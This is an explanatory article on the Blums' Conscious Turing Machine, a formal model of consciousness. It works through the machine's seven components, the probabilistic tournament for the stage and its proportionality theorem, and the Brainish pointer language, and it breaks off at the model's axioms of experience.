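# The formal architecture of Lenore and Manuel Blum's Conscious Turing Machine

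## What is the Conscious Turing Machine, and why is it built this way?

The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) is a mathematical model of consciousness. Its inventors, the theoretical computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, published the first version in 2020 and are still revising it. The model describes an abstract machine in which millions of processors compete at every clock tick to broadcast one short message to all the others. The Blums define what it means for such a machine to attend to something and to be aware of it, then examine how many of the phenomena people associate with consciousness the model can account for.

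Manuel Blum helped found complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and won the Turing Award. He was interested in consciousness before he did that work. As an MIT undergraduate he apprenticed himself to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who firmly told him not to study consciousness, according to the author notes in Blum and Blum (2022), *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*. Lenore Blum is a mathematician who, with Mike Shub and Steve Smale, developed a theory of computation over the real and complex numbers. Their son Avrim Blum, a machine-learning theorist, is the third author of a monograph on the CTM that the family is preparing.

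### Baars's theatre and Turing's machine

The model draws on global workspace theory, which the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and explained by comparing the mind to a theatre. Actors perform on a stage, which represents working memory, before a huge audience sitting in the dark. The audience members represent the mind's unconscious processors, which compete to get their own material onto the stage. A central executive, like a stage manager, directs the show. In this analogy, consciousness is the activity on the stage.

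*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) traces Baars's theory to artificial intelligence research on cognitive architectures. In Baars's theatre, the audience members consult among themselves about whom to send to the stage, but Blum and Blum (2023) object in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence* that he does not explain how they do it.

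Alan Turing dealt with a similar gap in 1937. People had computed for centuries without a formal definition of computing, and Turing supplied one by describing a deliberately simple machine. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) defines a Turing machine as having a finite set of states, an infinite tape divided into cells, and a head that reads one cell, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and switches to a new state. Turing called a function computable if a Turing machine can compute it. This definition let him prove, for example, that no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. The Blums want to do for consciousness what Turing did for computation, starting from a small formal object and seeing what follows.

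The Blums' own field, theoretical computer science, studies computation under limits on time and memory, which Turing had left out. In the 1960s, researchers noticed that many problems can be solved in principle but not in practice. For example, one way to find out whether a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables can be made true is to try every assignment, but there are 2^100 of them, about 10^30. Limits on time and memory shape the CTM throughout. The machine has a finite lifetime, its messages are short, and each match in the competition has to finish within one tick.

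### The seven parts

Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, the current statement of the model, define the CTM as a 7-tuple, meaning an ordered list of seven components:

(STM, LTM, Up-Tree, Down-Tree, Links, Input, Output)

Short-Term Memory (STM), the stage, is a buffer that holds exactly one message, which the Blums call a chunk, and broadcasts it. It does no computing and, despite its name, is hardly a memory.

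Long-Term Memory (LTM) is the audience, a collection of N processors that do all of the machine's substantial computing and lasting storage. Each processor runs its own algorithms on an internal clock 100 times faster than the machine's global clock, and stores every chunk it submits and every chunk it receives by broadcast. The Blums class all these processors as unconscious.

Two trees connect the processors to STM. The Up-Tree is a binary tree with a leaf in each processor and its root in STM, and chunks compete in it to reach STM. The Down-Tree has its root in STM and one branch to each processor, and it broadcasts the winning chunk to all of them. The broadcast takes one tick because it only copies the winner, whereas the climb takes 24 because it has to pick one chunk out of millions through pairwise matches.

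Links are two-way channels that form between pairs of processors over the machine's life and let them communicate without going through the stage. Input connects sensors to particular processors, which turn the raw signals into chunks. Output connects processors to actuators (an arm, a leg, a voice). These processors turn chunks into instructions that the actuators carry out.

The number of processors N and the lifetime T are parameters. In their own version, the Blums choose N = 2^24 (16,777,216) processors and T = 2^34 (about 17 billion) ticks. At 8 ticks a second, the machine lasts 2^31 seconds, or 68 years.

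Some of these numbers come from the brain. The human cortex has about 10^7 columns (small vertical groupings of neurons), a little over 2^23, and the Blums roughly double that to leave room for other important processors. They add that 2^24 is also easier to calculate with in one's head. The 8 ticks a second match the brain's alpha rhythm. For readers who prefer the faster gamma rhythm, the Blums use 64 ticks a second and a lifetime of 2^37 ticks, which again gives 68 years and suggests that they fitted the tick count to a human lifespan. The journal version, Blum and Blum (2022), *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*, had about 10^10 ticks at ten a second, a lifetime of only about 32 years. The exact values matter little, because the definition works for other sizes as long as N is a power of two, so that every leaf of the tree is at the same depth.

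### Conscious attention

The Blums define the CTM as paying *conscious attention* to a chunk when all LTM processors receive that chunk simultaneously.

The conscious event happens in the audience of processors, one tick after the chunk appears on the stage. Blum and Blum say they chose this to stress that any feeling of consciousness arises only after the processors, particularly those that model the world and handle inner speech, have received the broadcast.

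Up to 2023 the Blums called this event "conscious awareness". In their current papers, they use that phrase only for a stronger condition, in which the processors also look up what the words in the chunk refer to. Whichever term is used, the definition makes attention something one could check by inspecting the machine. The Blums acknowledge that it does not show that the machine feels anything.

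### "What's her name?"

In their favourite illustration, Blum and Blum ask you to suppose that your brain is a CTM. At a party, you see a woman you know but cannot recall her name. An hour later, while driving home, you remember it.

One processor submits the question "What's her name?" as an urgent request. It wins the competition and reaches the stage, which broadcasts it to all 16.8 million processors, and many of them start to work on it. One has a record that you met her in a neuroscience class, and this chunk wins a later competition and is broadcast too. That prompts another processor to contribute that she is interested in consciousness. A processor then mistakenly submits that her name probably begins with S, and the stage broadcasts that as well. Later, a different processor submits that T is more likely, and the broadcast of this chunk prompts another containing the name Tina,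 marked with great certainty. That chunk wins, and when every processor receives it, the machine pays conscious attention to the name for the first time, by the definition above.

At 8 ticks a second, an hour holds 28,800 broadcasts, so the whole exchange takes up a tiny share of the stage's time, and the same single slot could carry everything else needed at the party and during the drive. In this account, the name seems to come from nowhere because the search went on inside processors and only a few fragments of it reached the stage.

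### Departures from Baars

The CTM keeps the stage, the audience and the broadcast. Much of the rest of Baars's theatre the Blums changed or removed, and Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, give a list. The main items, with later additions, are these:

| | Baars's theatre | CTM |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A central executive | None |
| On the stage | Several actors | One actor with one chunk |
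| Access to the stage | Processors vie for it, by no stated procedure | A formally defined tournament |
| Input and output | Pass through working memory | Go directly to and from processors |
| Conscious event | Between input and the central executive | Reception of the broadcast by all processors |
| Buffers for rehearsing a phone number or picturing a route | Separate components outside long-term memory | Jobs for LTM processors |

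The Blums also build in an inner language, models of the world, and constant cycles of prediction and correction. They let existing software, such as a search engine or a game-playing program, serve as a processor.

Allowing only one chunk on the stage seems the oddest of these choices, since the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate for human short-term memory was seven chunks, give or take two. Blum and Blum give three reasons for the limit. It makes all processors work on the same information, whereas a stage big enough for a chunk from every processor would provide no focus at all. It keeps the model simple. It also tests whether the theatre can work in the extreme case, with one actor and no manager. The last two reasons concern method and are not evidence that minds work this way. The first does bear on minds, though it supports a small number more than it supports one. The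 restriction is milder in practice than it sounds, because a few chunks can take turns, and a processor can keep a thought going for many ticks by resubmitting a chunk after each broadcast.

The CTM's lack of a central executive matters more. An executive would have to know which processors have the expertise, time and inclination to deal with each problem as it comes up, and Blum and Blum point out that Baars does not say how it could know that. *CTM-AI* (2026), a paper on a working system modelled on the CTM, gives the example of trying to recall a forgotten name, when nobody can say beforehand which memories will be relevant or how to combine them. In the CTM, a processor with a problem submits it. If the request wins, every processor receives it, and those with something to offer respond. The Blums are fond of a remark that a visiting admiral made to McCulloch's group in 1959, that in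 the navy the ship with the information, not the flagship, commands the fleet.

The drawback of this arrangement is that a request and its answer each reach the stage only with some probability, and a wrong answer can get there first, as the letter S did. The machine is also still fairly centralised, with one stage, one tree and one clock, but none of those parts needs information about what any processor is good at. The tree compares numbers, and the stage broadcasts what it receives. From this the Blums predict that neither consciousness nor general intelligence needs a central executive. A model that runs without one can show the weaker claim that a workspace design does not require one.

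The Blums mostly cite simplicity and consistency with neuroscience as reasons for attaching input and output to processors. Their account of blindsight, a condition in which people insist that they cannot see yet steer around obstacles, shows the benefit more clearly. In a CTM, a break in the Up-Tree could keep visual chunks off the stage. The vision processors would still get their input and could pass it over links to the processor that controls walking. This explanation would not work if all input had to cross the stage first.

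### Why the name misleads

The CTM is not a Turing machine. Both are 7-tuples, but the Blums call that a coincidence, and the two lists have little in common. A Turing machine's seven items include its states, alphabets and transition rule.

The CTM's individual processors are random-access machines rather than Turing machines. Both kinds of machine can compute exactly the same functions, but a random-access machine can go straight to any location in memory, as an ordinary computer does. The processors need this ability because they must look up the words in a broadcast within a fraction of a tick. By the end of its life, a processor holds roughly 2^34 (about 17 billion) broadcast chunks. A random-access machine can find an entry in a sorted list of that length with about 34 comparisons, by repeatedly halving the list. A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time and might have to travel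 past every entry.

The Blums also depart from Turing more fundamentally, by holding that consciousness depends on what is "under the hood", meaning how a machine gets from input to output. In Turing's theory, only the input-output map matters, and two machines that always give the same outputs for the same inputs compute the same function. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine, including the CTM, so the Blums face the question of whether that simulation would be conscious.

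Blum and Blum argue that a step-by-step simulator of the Conscious Turing Machine would not experience the simultaneous reception of a broadcast by millions of processors. It would update the processors one after another and only record that the reception was simultaneous.

Conscious attention requires simultaneous reception by definition, so the simulator, which has none, lacks conscious attention. Concluding that it also lacks the *feeling* of consciousness requires the premise that real simultaneity matters to feeling, which the Blums assert but do not derive. Many people who think the right computation is enough for a mind would reject that premise, on the grounds that a slow, one-step-at-a-time version preserves every relation between the parts except their timing. The premise also seems to rule out more than Turing machines, since an ordinary program that updated the processors in turn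 would presumably lack simultaneous reception too. The Blums do say that the CTM need not be the only machine that could have such feelings.

The Blums also do not intend the CTM as a model of the brain, despite its references to cortical columns and the alpha rhythm. They call it far too simple for that, and they knowingly depart from biology in places. In people, one of the two main streams of visual processing never becomes conscious, whereas in the CTM every processor competes for the stage. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* treats the CTM as a true toy model, a minimal conscious system rather than a simulation of a brain, so a new count of cortical columns would not refute it. Blum and Blum ask readers to judge the model by what it contributes to the understanding of consciousness, and they look for agreement with psychology and neuroscience only at a high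 level, well above individual neurons.

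## How does one chunk win the stage?

Every processor in the CTM submits a chunk at every tick. A tournament in the Up-Tree picks one of that tick's 16,777,216 chunks, which reaches the stage 24 ticks after submission. The Blums specify the tournament more fully than most other parts of the model, and they have a theorem about it that readers can check by hand.

### What a chunk contains

In their current paper, Blum and Blum define a chunk as

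⟨address, time, gist, value; auxiliary information⟩

The address identifies the processor that made the chunk, and with 2^24 processors it takes 24 bits. The time is the tick of submission. The gist is the content, a short phrase in the machine's inner language. The value is a signed number. Its size reflects how important, urgent or certain the processor rates the gist, and its sign marks the gist as good or bad news. A fuel gauge running low, for instance, submits increasingly negative values. A processor with nothing to report must still submit a chunk, which in the 2021 paper has an empty gist and value 0.

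The auxiliary information is a pair of numbers, *intensity* and *mood*. When a chunk is submitted, its intensity is its value without the sign, and its mood is the value itself, so a chunk with value −3 starts with intensity 3 and mood −3. These two numbers change as the chunk climbs, while the address, time, gist and value stay the same. In 2021, Blum and Blum listed the same contents as a 6-tuple, ⟨address, time, gist, weight, intensity, mood⟩, using "weight" for what they now call value.

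### One match

Chunks meet in pairs, and each winner moves up a level and meets a new neighbour at the next tick. Every node above the leaves holds a small circuit containing what the Blums call a *coin-flip neuron*. The circuit applies a fixed function f to both chunks, which turns each into a non-negative number, its *f-value*. In the simplest version the f-value is just the intensity. If the two f-values are f1 and f2, the first chunk wins with probability

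f1 / (f1 + f2)

and otherwise the second one does. If both are zero, the circuit tosses a fair coin.

Unlike a tennis player, a winning chunk gains the strength of the opponent it beats. The loser drops out, and its intensity and mood are added to the winner's. A chunk of intensity 3 that beats a chunk of intensity 1 therefore enters its next match with intensity 4.

A match has to finish within one tick because a new tournament starts at every tick. When one batch of chunks is at level 5, the batch behind it is at level 4, and a node that needed two ticks would still be busy when the next pair arrived. According to Blum and Blum, the circuit has to compute f twice, add and divide, make a random choice, copy the winner's fixed fields, and add up the intensities and moods in that time. Copying more bits takes more work, so the length of a tick limits the size of a chunk.

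The Blums base that ceiling on an amount of English, or the same content in the inner language, rather than on any circuit speed. In 2021 they allowed about two lines, which they put at very roughly 2^14 (16,384) bits. In 2022 they allowed about one line, or 2^10 (1,024) bits. The running totals add little to this, since the sum of 2^24 whole numbers needs at most 24 bits more than the largest number.

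### Why toss coins?

The Blums first defined a deterministic tournament, in which the chunk with the higher f-value always wins, a tie goes to the smaller address, and intensities add up as before. They illustrate the problem with this tournament using four processors, a, b, c and d, whose chunks have the values 3, 3, 1 and 4.

Chunk a ties with b, wins on its address and moves up with intensity 6. Chunk d beats c and moves up with intensity 5. In the final, a beats d by 6 to 5, although d had the highest value of the four. If b and c swap places, a beats c and moves up with intensity 4, d beats b and moves up with intensity 7, and d wins the final. The winner therefore depends on where the chunks are placed. Since processors cannot move around in the tree, some would have a permanent advantage.

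With coin flips, the order of the chunks no longer affects their chances of winning. In the original order, a beats b with probability 3/6 and then wins the final, 6 against 5, with probability 6/11, so its overall chance is 3/11. After the swap, a beats c with probability 3/4 and wins the final, 4 against 7, with probability 4/11, so its overall chance is still 3/11.

The coins alone would not achieve this. Suppose that winners kept their own intensity instead of adding the loser's. Chunk a would beat b half the time, then meet d with probability 4/5 or c with probability 1/5, which gives it a chance of

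1/2 × (4/5 × 3/7 + 1/5 × 3/4) ≈ 0.25

After the swap, a would have an easier first match, and its chance would be

3/4 × (3/7 × 1/2 + 4/7 × 3/7) ≈ 0.34

| Chunk and value | With summing, either order | Without summing, order a, b, c, d | Without summing, order a, c, b, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: 3 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| b: 3 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| c: 1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
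| d: 4 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

### The theorem

If f is *additive*, a chunk's chance of reaching the stage equals its f-value at submission divided by the sum of the f-values of all N submitted chunks. Additive means that the f-value of the chunk that moves into a node equals the sum of the f-values of the two chunks that competed for it. Intensity is additive because every node adds up the intensities. The size of the value alone is not additive because it stays the same on the way up, and a tournament that used it would be the one without summing.

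As proof, Blum and Blum offered only the remark that the theorem is self-evident from a four-chunk example, and their 2022 papers refer readers back to that one. A real proof is short, though. Follow one chunk up the tree. Let F0 be its f-value at its leaf, F1 the f-value of whichever chunk ends up in the node above, and so on up to F24 at the root. By additivity, each of these numbers is the sum of the f-values of all the chunks submitted below that node, whoever won the matches there. So the tosses cannot affect them. If the chunk has survived as far as level s − 1, it wins its next match with probability F(s−1)/F(s). The tosses at different nodes are independent, so the chance of winning all 24 matches is the product

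F0/F1 × F1/F2 × F2/F3 × … × F23/F24 = F0/F24

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. F24 is the total over all processors, and the seating only ever affected the terms that cancelled. (If every f-value is zero, all matches are fair tosses and each chunk has a chance of 2^−24.)

The Blums also state the theorem in terms of time, with each chunk on stage for a share of the time proportional to its f-value. This holds as a long-run average, provided the values stay the same for many ticks. They add that rearranging the processors does not affect the sequence of broadcasts, which is slightly too strong. Rearrangement does not change the probability of each sequence, but a given run of tosses could well produce a different winner. The Blums would also allow the tosses to come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long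 sequence that no efficient program can tell from real coin tosses.

Even a simple f can fail to be additive, such as the size of the mood ignoring its sign. Blum and Blum describe two neighbouring chunks with values +100 and −100 in a tree where all the others have +1. One of the two wins their match, but its mood is now 0, so it is certain to lose the next. In their illustration, you spot a $10 bill and someone else picks it up, and you become conscious of neither the pleasure nor the loss, which they find unlikely. The order of the chunks again affects the result. With four chunks of +100, −100, +1 and +2 in that order, neither of the ±100 chunks can win. If the middle two chunks are swapped, one of the ±100 chunks wins about 98% of the time.

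One might ask why the machine needs a tournament when each processor could simply work out its own chance. The trouble is that a processor knows its own f-value but not the total. Adding up N numbers in pairs takes log2 N steps, 24 in this case, and the tree makes the selection during the same climb. (*CTM-AI*, with fewer than ten active processors, does without the tree and makes a single draw in which the odds are not proportional to the scores.)

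The winning chunk arrives on the stage with the summed intensity and summed mood of all the chunks submitted at that tick, and the broadcast delivers both sums to every processor. Dividing them by N gives the averages. The Blums define the machine's current mood as the summed mood in the broadcast, and call it "optimistic" if positive and "pessimistic" if negative. In the 2021 version, a processor unsure which sign to give a gist in its next submission copies the sign of the current mood.

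### Disposition

With intensity as the f-value, good and bad news of the same size have the same chance. Blum and Blum generalise this to

f = intensity + d × mood

where d is a constant between −1 and +1 that they call the machine's *disposition*. The function is still additive, since the nodes add up both parts, so the theorem still applies.

If the four chunks have the values +3, −3, +1 and −4, and d = 0.5, their f-values are 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. These sum to 9.5, so their chances of winning are 9/19, 3/19, 3/19 and 4/19. The +3 chunk is three times as likely to win as the −3 chunk, and more than twice as likely as the −4 chunk, which would have been the most likely winner at d = 0.

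At d = +1, every negative chunk has an f-value of zero. Only the +3 and +1 chunks can win, with chances of 3/4 and 1/4, and the Blums call such a machine manic. At d = −1, only the −3 and −4 chunks can win, with chances of 3/7 and 4/7, and the machine is "hopelessly depressed". In a manic machine, a single chunk of value +0.001 would keep any number of strongly negative chunks off the stage. If there were no positive chunks, every f-value would be zero and the machine would pick the winner uniformly at random, so a chunk signalling severe pain would be no more likely to win than one signalling mild discomfort.

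The Blums see no way out of the depressed state except a reboot that makes the disposition less extreme. From this they predict that shock therapy will prove as useful for mania as for depression in humans. The symmetry comes from the formula, which treats d and −d alike. Whether it carries over to patients depends on the model's assumptions that mania and depression are opposite settings of one parameter and that a shock moves that parameter towards the middle.

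### Drowned out by faint chunks

Blum and Blum have another argument for coin flips. Suppose that chunk A has a value of 1,024 (2^10), chunk B's value is higher by 1, and every other processor submits a chunk of value 1, which they call negligible. A deterministic machine would broadcast the same one of the two at every tick while their values stayed the same. In the probabilistic machine, they write, A and B each win with probability about 1/2.

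With 2^24 processors, this is wrong. The theorem compares A with the sum of all the chunks, and there are 16,777,214 faint ones. A's chance is

1,024 / (1,024 + 1,025 + 16,777,214) ≈ 1/16,000

and B's is practically the same. At 8 ticks a second, A would reach the stage about once every 34 minutes, and more than 99.98% of broadcasts would carry faint chunks. Elsewhere in the paper the Blums describe what happens when all chunks have the same value: they flit in and out of the stage at random, and the machine loses anything resembling sustained attention. They call this a seemingly unconscious state, and the machine in their example would be very nearly in it.

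Oddly, the deterministic tournament prevents many faint chunks from swamping a strong one, because a subtree that contains a strong chunk always outweighs an equally large subtree of faint ones. Swamping can happen under the proportional rule.

The example holds only if the faint chunks are negligible in total. For A and B to win at least 49% of the time each, the others' combined value can be only about 40, an average of roughly 2.4 millionths each. That is possible if nearly every processor submits an empty chunk with value 0. If the others stay at 1, A and B would need values of around 400 million. A different f would also work. If the nodes added up the cubes of the values' sizes, A and B would have 2^30 each, the others would have 2^24 in total, and A and B would each win 49.6% of the time. Squares would not be enough, since A and B would each have only about 1 chance in 18. The Blums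 mention, when discussing sleep, that the odds could follow some increasing function of a value's size, but their appendix does not construct one.

So the theorem still holds, but the example needs different numbers. The correction affects how to read the Blums' explanations of pain, sleep and focus, many of which rely on a processor giving its chunk a high enough value. That value has to be high compared with the sum of all the other chunks' values, so exceeding the next-highest value is not enough.

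In a footnote about urgent requests, the Blums suggest that a processor that needs help can set the size of its value equal to the total intensity in the latest broadcast, and that it will then win with probability at least 1/2. If that total is I and the combined intensity of all the other chunks in the new tournament is R, the processor's chunk wins with probability I/(I + R), which is at least 1/2 as long as R is no bigger than I. In a machine where every other processor submits 1, the size of the urgent chunk's value would be about 16.8 million, some 16,000 times A's value.

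The guarantee has conditions that the footnote leaves out. The total is 25 ticks old when it reaches the processor, so R may exceed I if the others have raised their values since then. The guarantee also holds for only one bidder at a time. If two processors bid I in the same tick and R equals I, each wins with probability 1/3. With ten bidders, the probability is 1/11. Two processors that kept applying the rule would more than double the total every 25 ticks. Nothing in the tree prevents this, so the learning algorithm inside each processor has to limit its bids.

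### Delay and throughput

A winning chunk submitted at tick t reaches the stage at t + 24, and all processors receive it at t + 25. Despite this delay, there is one broadcast per tick, because a new tournament starts every tick while earlier ones are still moving up the tree.

The tree's height affects the delay but not the throughput. Blum and Blum consider a tree in which each node has eight children and picks a winner among them in one tick, while the binary tree takes three ticks to do the same. This tree needs 8 levels for 2^24 processors, so the delay falls to 9 ticks. The proportionality proof still holds because the same terms cancel.

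| Ticks per second | Broadcasts per second | Delay, binary tree | Delay, eight children per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 64 | 64 | 0.39 s | 0.14 s |

High throughput does not shorten an exchange between processors through the stage. A question takes 25 ticks to reach the other processors and the answer takes another 25 to come back, so at 8 ticks a second the exchange lasts at least 6.25 seconds, even if both chunks win at the first attempt.

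The Blums compare this delay with human ones, but the human figure they use keeps changing. In 2021 they cited experiments, going back to the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's in 1985, that found 300 milliseconds or more between an unconscious decision and the feeling of having made it. In 2022 they calculated a delay of 2.4 seconds, for 10^7 processors at ten ticks a second, and remarked that, "curiously", people seem to take about that long to become aware of such decisions. In the journal version of the same paper, they liken the climb to a phase of perception that lasts about 100 to 300 milliseconds. In the current paper they prefer the eight-child tree, whose climb of 0.8 seconds "better mirrors" the brain. The tick rate and the number of children are free choices, and the settings in the table above give delays from 0.14 to 3.1 seconds. A match with one of these human figures is therefore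 no evidence for the model, and a mismatch would be only weak evidence against it, though a binary tree at 8 or 10 ticks a second is clearly far too slow for perception.

The tournament does suggest a different reading of Libet's result, which does not depend on the exact numbers. When a processor submits the winning chunk, 25 ticks before all processors receive it, it has only made a proposal in competition with others. Blum and Blum conclude that the decision may not have been fully made at that point. In the probabilistic tree, the decision is made at the last coin toss, which happens at the root, and every processor receives the result one tick later.

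## What is Brainish, and how do its words get meaning?

Processors must read the gists that the tournament carries up the tree, although the tournament itself only compares numbers. Because each processor has its own internal code, they need a shared language, which the Blums call Brainish. The Blums' argument that the machine has feelings depends on how Brainish words get their meanings.

### From inner pictures to pointers

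In 2021, Blum and Blum described Brainish informally, as a language of images, sounds, sensations and thoughts that is much more expressive than English or Chinese. A gist in Brainish could be a rough sketch of some well-dressed people talking, the sentence "I don't know any of the people here", or a desire to leave. Their main evidence for this expressiveness was dreams. Sleep shuts off the senses, so the brain must make up everything a dreamer sees and hears, and the dream can still seem real. They attributed the feeling of consciousness mainly to the expressiveness of Brainish, although they had not defined any of its words.

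In the current version, Blum and Blum define a Brainish word as a pair ⟨p, t⟩, where p is a processor's address and t is a time. The word points to the chunk that processor p submitted at tick t, provided that this chunk won its tournament and the stage broadcast it. That chunk is the word's *meaning*. A gist is a collection of at most eight words, though an earlier passage in the same paper still allows 20.

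A word takes 58 bits, 24 for the address and 34 for the time. Eight words take 464 bits, well under the 1,024 the Blums allowed in 2022, but 20 words would take 1,160 and exceed that limit. A gist could not hold whole chunks instead of pointers, because each chunk contains a gist of its own.

Pointers help only if every processor can follow them. Each processor stores the broadcast chunks in what the Blums call its *global dictionary*. All copies are identical, so a word leads every processor to the same entry. The dictionary gains one word per tick. A processor's own submissions form its *local dictionary*, and most of them never reach the stage and so never become words. The address isn't needed to look up a word, because each tick's tournament has only one winner and the time alone identifies the chunk.

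The Blums call a word *primal* if it points to a chunk with an empty gist. Any other word is a *fusion* of the words in its chunk's gist. With one layer of fusion, a short pointer can combine eight primal words. With two layers it can combine 64, and with four, 4,096.

A processor can use a word only after the broadcast has reached it, which happens 25 ticks after submission in the binary tree. Every word in a gist therefore refers to a chunk submitted at least 25 ticks earlier. If you look up a word, then a word in its gist, and so on, the times keep falling but cannot go below zero, so you eventually reach a chunk whose gist contains no words. That chunk's word is primal, and all meaning in Brainish derives from primal words. An English dictionary, by contrast, defines words only by other words, so some of its definitions must be circular.

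A gist records which words it contains but not their order, and the Blums have not yet specified a grammar, so a gist with the words DOG, BITES and MAN would not show who bit whom. A processor could solve this by first broadcasting a chunk that combines DOG with a word for the biter's role, then using the pointer to that chunk. But that chunk would have to win a tournament before any gist could refer to it.

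Paul Liang, a machine-learning researcher, used the same name for something different in *Brainish* (2022). Liang combined words, images, audio and sensations in representations that a program can compute with, and tested a simple version on prediction and retrieval tasks using real image, text and audio data. Retrieval, such as finding the picture that goes with a caption, requires a measure of how close two meanings are. The pointer language has no such measure, and ⟨p, t⟩ and ⟨p, t+1⟩ may stand for nearly the same thing or for unrelated things. The processors in *CTM-AI* use neither form of Brainish and write their gists in English.

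### A newborn machine's first words

To show how the language could start from nothing, Blum and Blum follow a newborn CTM. At tick 0 its processors have no words, so the first chunk to win has an empty gist. The pointer to that chunk, ⟨p0, 0⟩, is the first Brainish word, which the Blums translate as BLOB0. They take the chunk to be a first sketch of both the newborn and the world, which the machine does not yet distinguish. The chunk itself holds an address, a time, an empty gist, a value and two sums, none of which indicates this interpretation.

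Meanwhile, a processor that monitors oxygen detects that the level is too low and submits chunks with increasingly negative values. Their gists are also empty. Eventually one of these chunks wins the competition, and the stage broadcasts what the Blums call a scream for help.

Every processor stores this chunk and starts trying to make the value less negative, which requires changing what the gauge measures. No processor has a method for this yet, so those that control actuators try whatever they can, and the infant flails its arms and legs, urinates and cries. Crying opens the lungs, so the infant takes its first breath and the gauge's values return to normal. When another strongly negative chunk arrives, the infant cries again, and it soon learns to cry in response to anything bad.

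The pointer to the oxygen gauge's chunk, ⟨p1, t1⟩, is now a primal word for pain, PAIN1. Any of the gauge's winning chunks would do, so the machine gets many words for this one episode. Another processor can then put the first two words together in a gist, ⟨p0, 0⟩⟨p1, t1⟩, which the Blums translate as "BLOB0 is in PAIN1". If that chunk wins too, the pointer to it is a fused word. Others follow in the same way:

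| Word | Chunk it points to | Gist of that chunk | Blums' translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨p0, 0⟩ | The first broadcast | Empty | BLOB0 |
| ⟨p1, t1⟩ | The oxygen gauge's alarm | Empty | PAIN1 |
| ⟨p2, t2⟩ | A later processor's comment | ⟨p0, 0⟩⟨p1, t1⟩ | A fusion of BLOB0 and PAIN1 |
| ⟨p3, t3⟩ | The voice processor's report that crying worked | Empty | CRY |
| ⟨p4, t4⟩ | The fuel gauge's alarm | Anything, for example empty | HUNGER_PAIN |

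Processors respond this way because the Blums build the same rules into all of them. Each prefers higher values to lower ones, so it prefers −2 to −4. A processor spends part of its free time on each broadcast it receives, and spends more when the chunk's value has a larger magnitude. If the value is negative, the processor must spend this time making it less negative. If the magnitude exceeds the processor's own threshold, the processor must look up the words in the gist. If the value is also negative, it must work on the problem for as much of its time as possible, even if that means neglecting essential duties. The Blums deliberately set no matching requirement for strongly positive values, which leave processors free to do anything.

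The 2021 model used a less precise mechanism, the *interrupt constant* L. When a chunk with an intensity of at least L reached the stage, every processor had to put aside its current work and attend to the cause, whether the news was good or bad. But a chunk's intensity at the stage is the sum of the intensities of all 16.8 million submissions. Taken literally, the rule could let many low-intensity chunks trigger the interrupt while the stage was broadcasting something trivial. The current rule avoids this by using the winning chunk's own value.

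### Sketches and the SELF label

The Blums call the machine's picture of itself and its surroundings the *Model-of-the-World*. In their 2021 version, a group of specialised processors built it. In the current version, every processor helps build it, and the Blums refer to these contributions collectively as the Model-of-the-World processor.

The model consists of *sketches*, which are broadcast chunks that describe something in the outer world, such as a rose, or in the inner world, such as an idea or a desire. A sketch's name is the pointer to it. A processor labels a sketch by broadcasting a two-word gist containing the sketch's name and the label. A rose might get a single label that combines bright red, sweet smell and silky touch. Since the words in a gist have no order, the pair does not show which word is the name and which is the label, so labelling already needs some of the missing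 grammar.

At first the blob stands for everything, including the mother who brings food. When the infant finds that it is separate from the food source, the Model-of-the-World processor replaces the blob with two sketches and labels one of them SELF. The Blums give a chunk for PAIN1 but not for SELF, saying only that the processor creates "relevant chunks".

The Blums are more specific about how the label SELF spreads to a leg. The Model-of-the-World processor moves its sketch of the leg, which makes the motor processor command the real leg to move, and the sensors then confirm the movement. After enough repetitions, the sketch gets the label. The Blums note that a newborn's mother would also pass this test, because she comes whenever the infant cries. They answer that she will sometimes fail to come and will then lose the label. A leg that has gone to sleep also fails to respond, so the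 test must depend on how often something responds, and the Blums set no cut-off.

People often ask the Blums whether the machine's sketch of itself must contain a sketch of itself, and so on for ever. They reply that each copy is less detailed than the last, until nothing is left. A firmer argument is that pointers only go backward, so a sketch can refer only to earlier sketches and the series has to stop.

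The Blums attribute several disorders to wrong labels. A person may beg for the amputation of a healthy leg if its sketch loses the label SELF, and has a phantom limb if the sketch of an amputated arm keeps that label. In paranoia, the sketch of a best friend is labeled SPY. Such accounts are easy to produce, because one can invent a suitable label for almost any delusion, and they explain little about why a label goes wrong.

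In *Digging into CTM's consciousness*, Cui, Wu and Madlener (2025) propose a more detailed design. They keep the Model-of-the-World processor for modelling and add two processors, one to generate instructions and one to generate thoughts. They define the machine as self-consciously aware when all processors receive a suitable chunk from these three. They also argue that the CTM could generate consciousness "for certain", because it meets four requirements taken from existing theories, such as monitoring itself and sharing information globally. They do not establish that meeting these requirements is enough for consciousness, which the argument requires.

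### From attention to awareness

Conscious attention requires only that all processors receive a chunk simultaneously. For conscious awareness, the Blums now also require *unpacking*.

A processor unpacks a word by retrieving and reading the chunk that the word points to. It unpacks a chunk by reading the chunk's parts and unpacking every word in its gist. The CTM as a whole unpacks a broadcast chunk when all processors unpack it within the same tick. *Conscious awareness* arises when the CTM pays conscious attention to a chunk and unpacks it.

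The processors read the chunks behind the eight words, but they do not have to look up the words in those chunks. A processor does not need to search the dictionary for the eight words because, with one winner per tick, a word's time gives its position in the list. Searching could take up to 34 steps a word, or 272 in total, and a processor has only 100 steps per tick.

The built-in rules guarantee awareness of a chunk only if the size of its value exceeds every processor's threshold. A chunk that falls short of this can still win the tournament, in which case the machine attends to it but may well never become aware of it.

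None of this mentions experience yet. Blum and Blum bring it in with two axioms:

- **Global Broadcast Axiom:** when all processors simultaneously receive a broadcast chunk, this evokes a unitary experience in the CTM.
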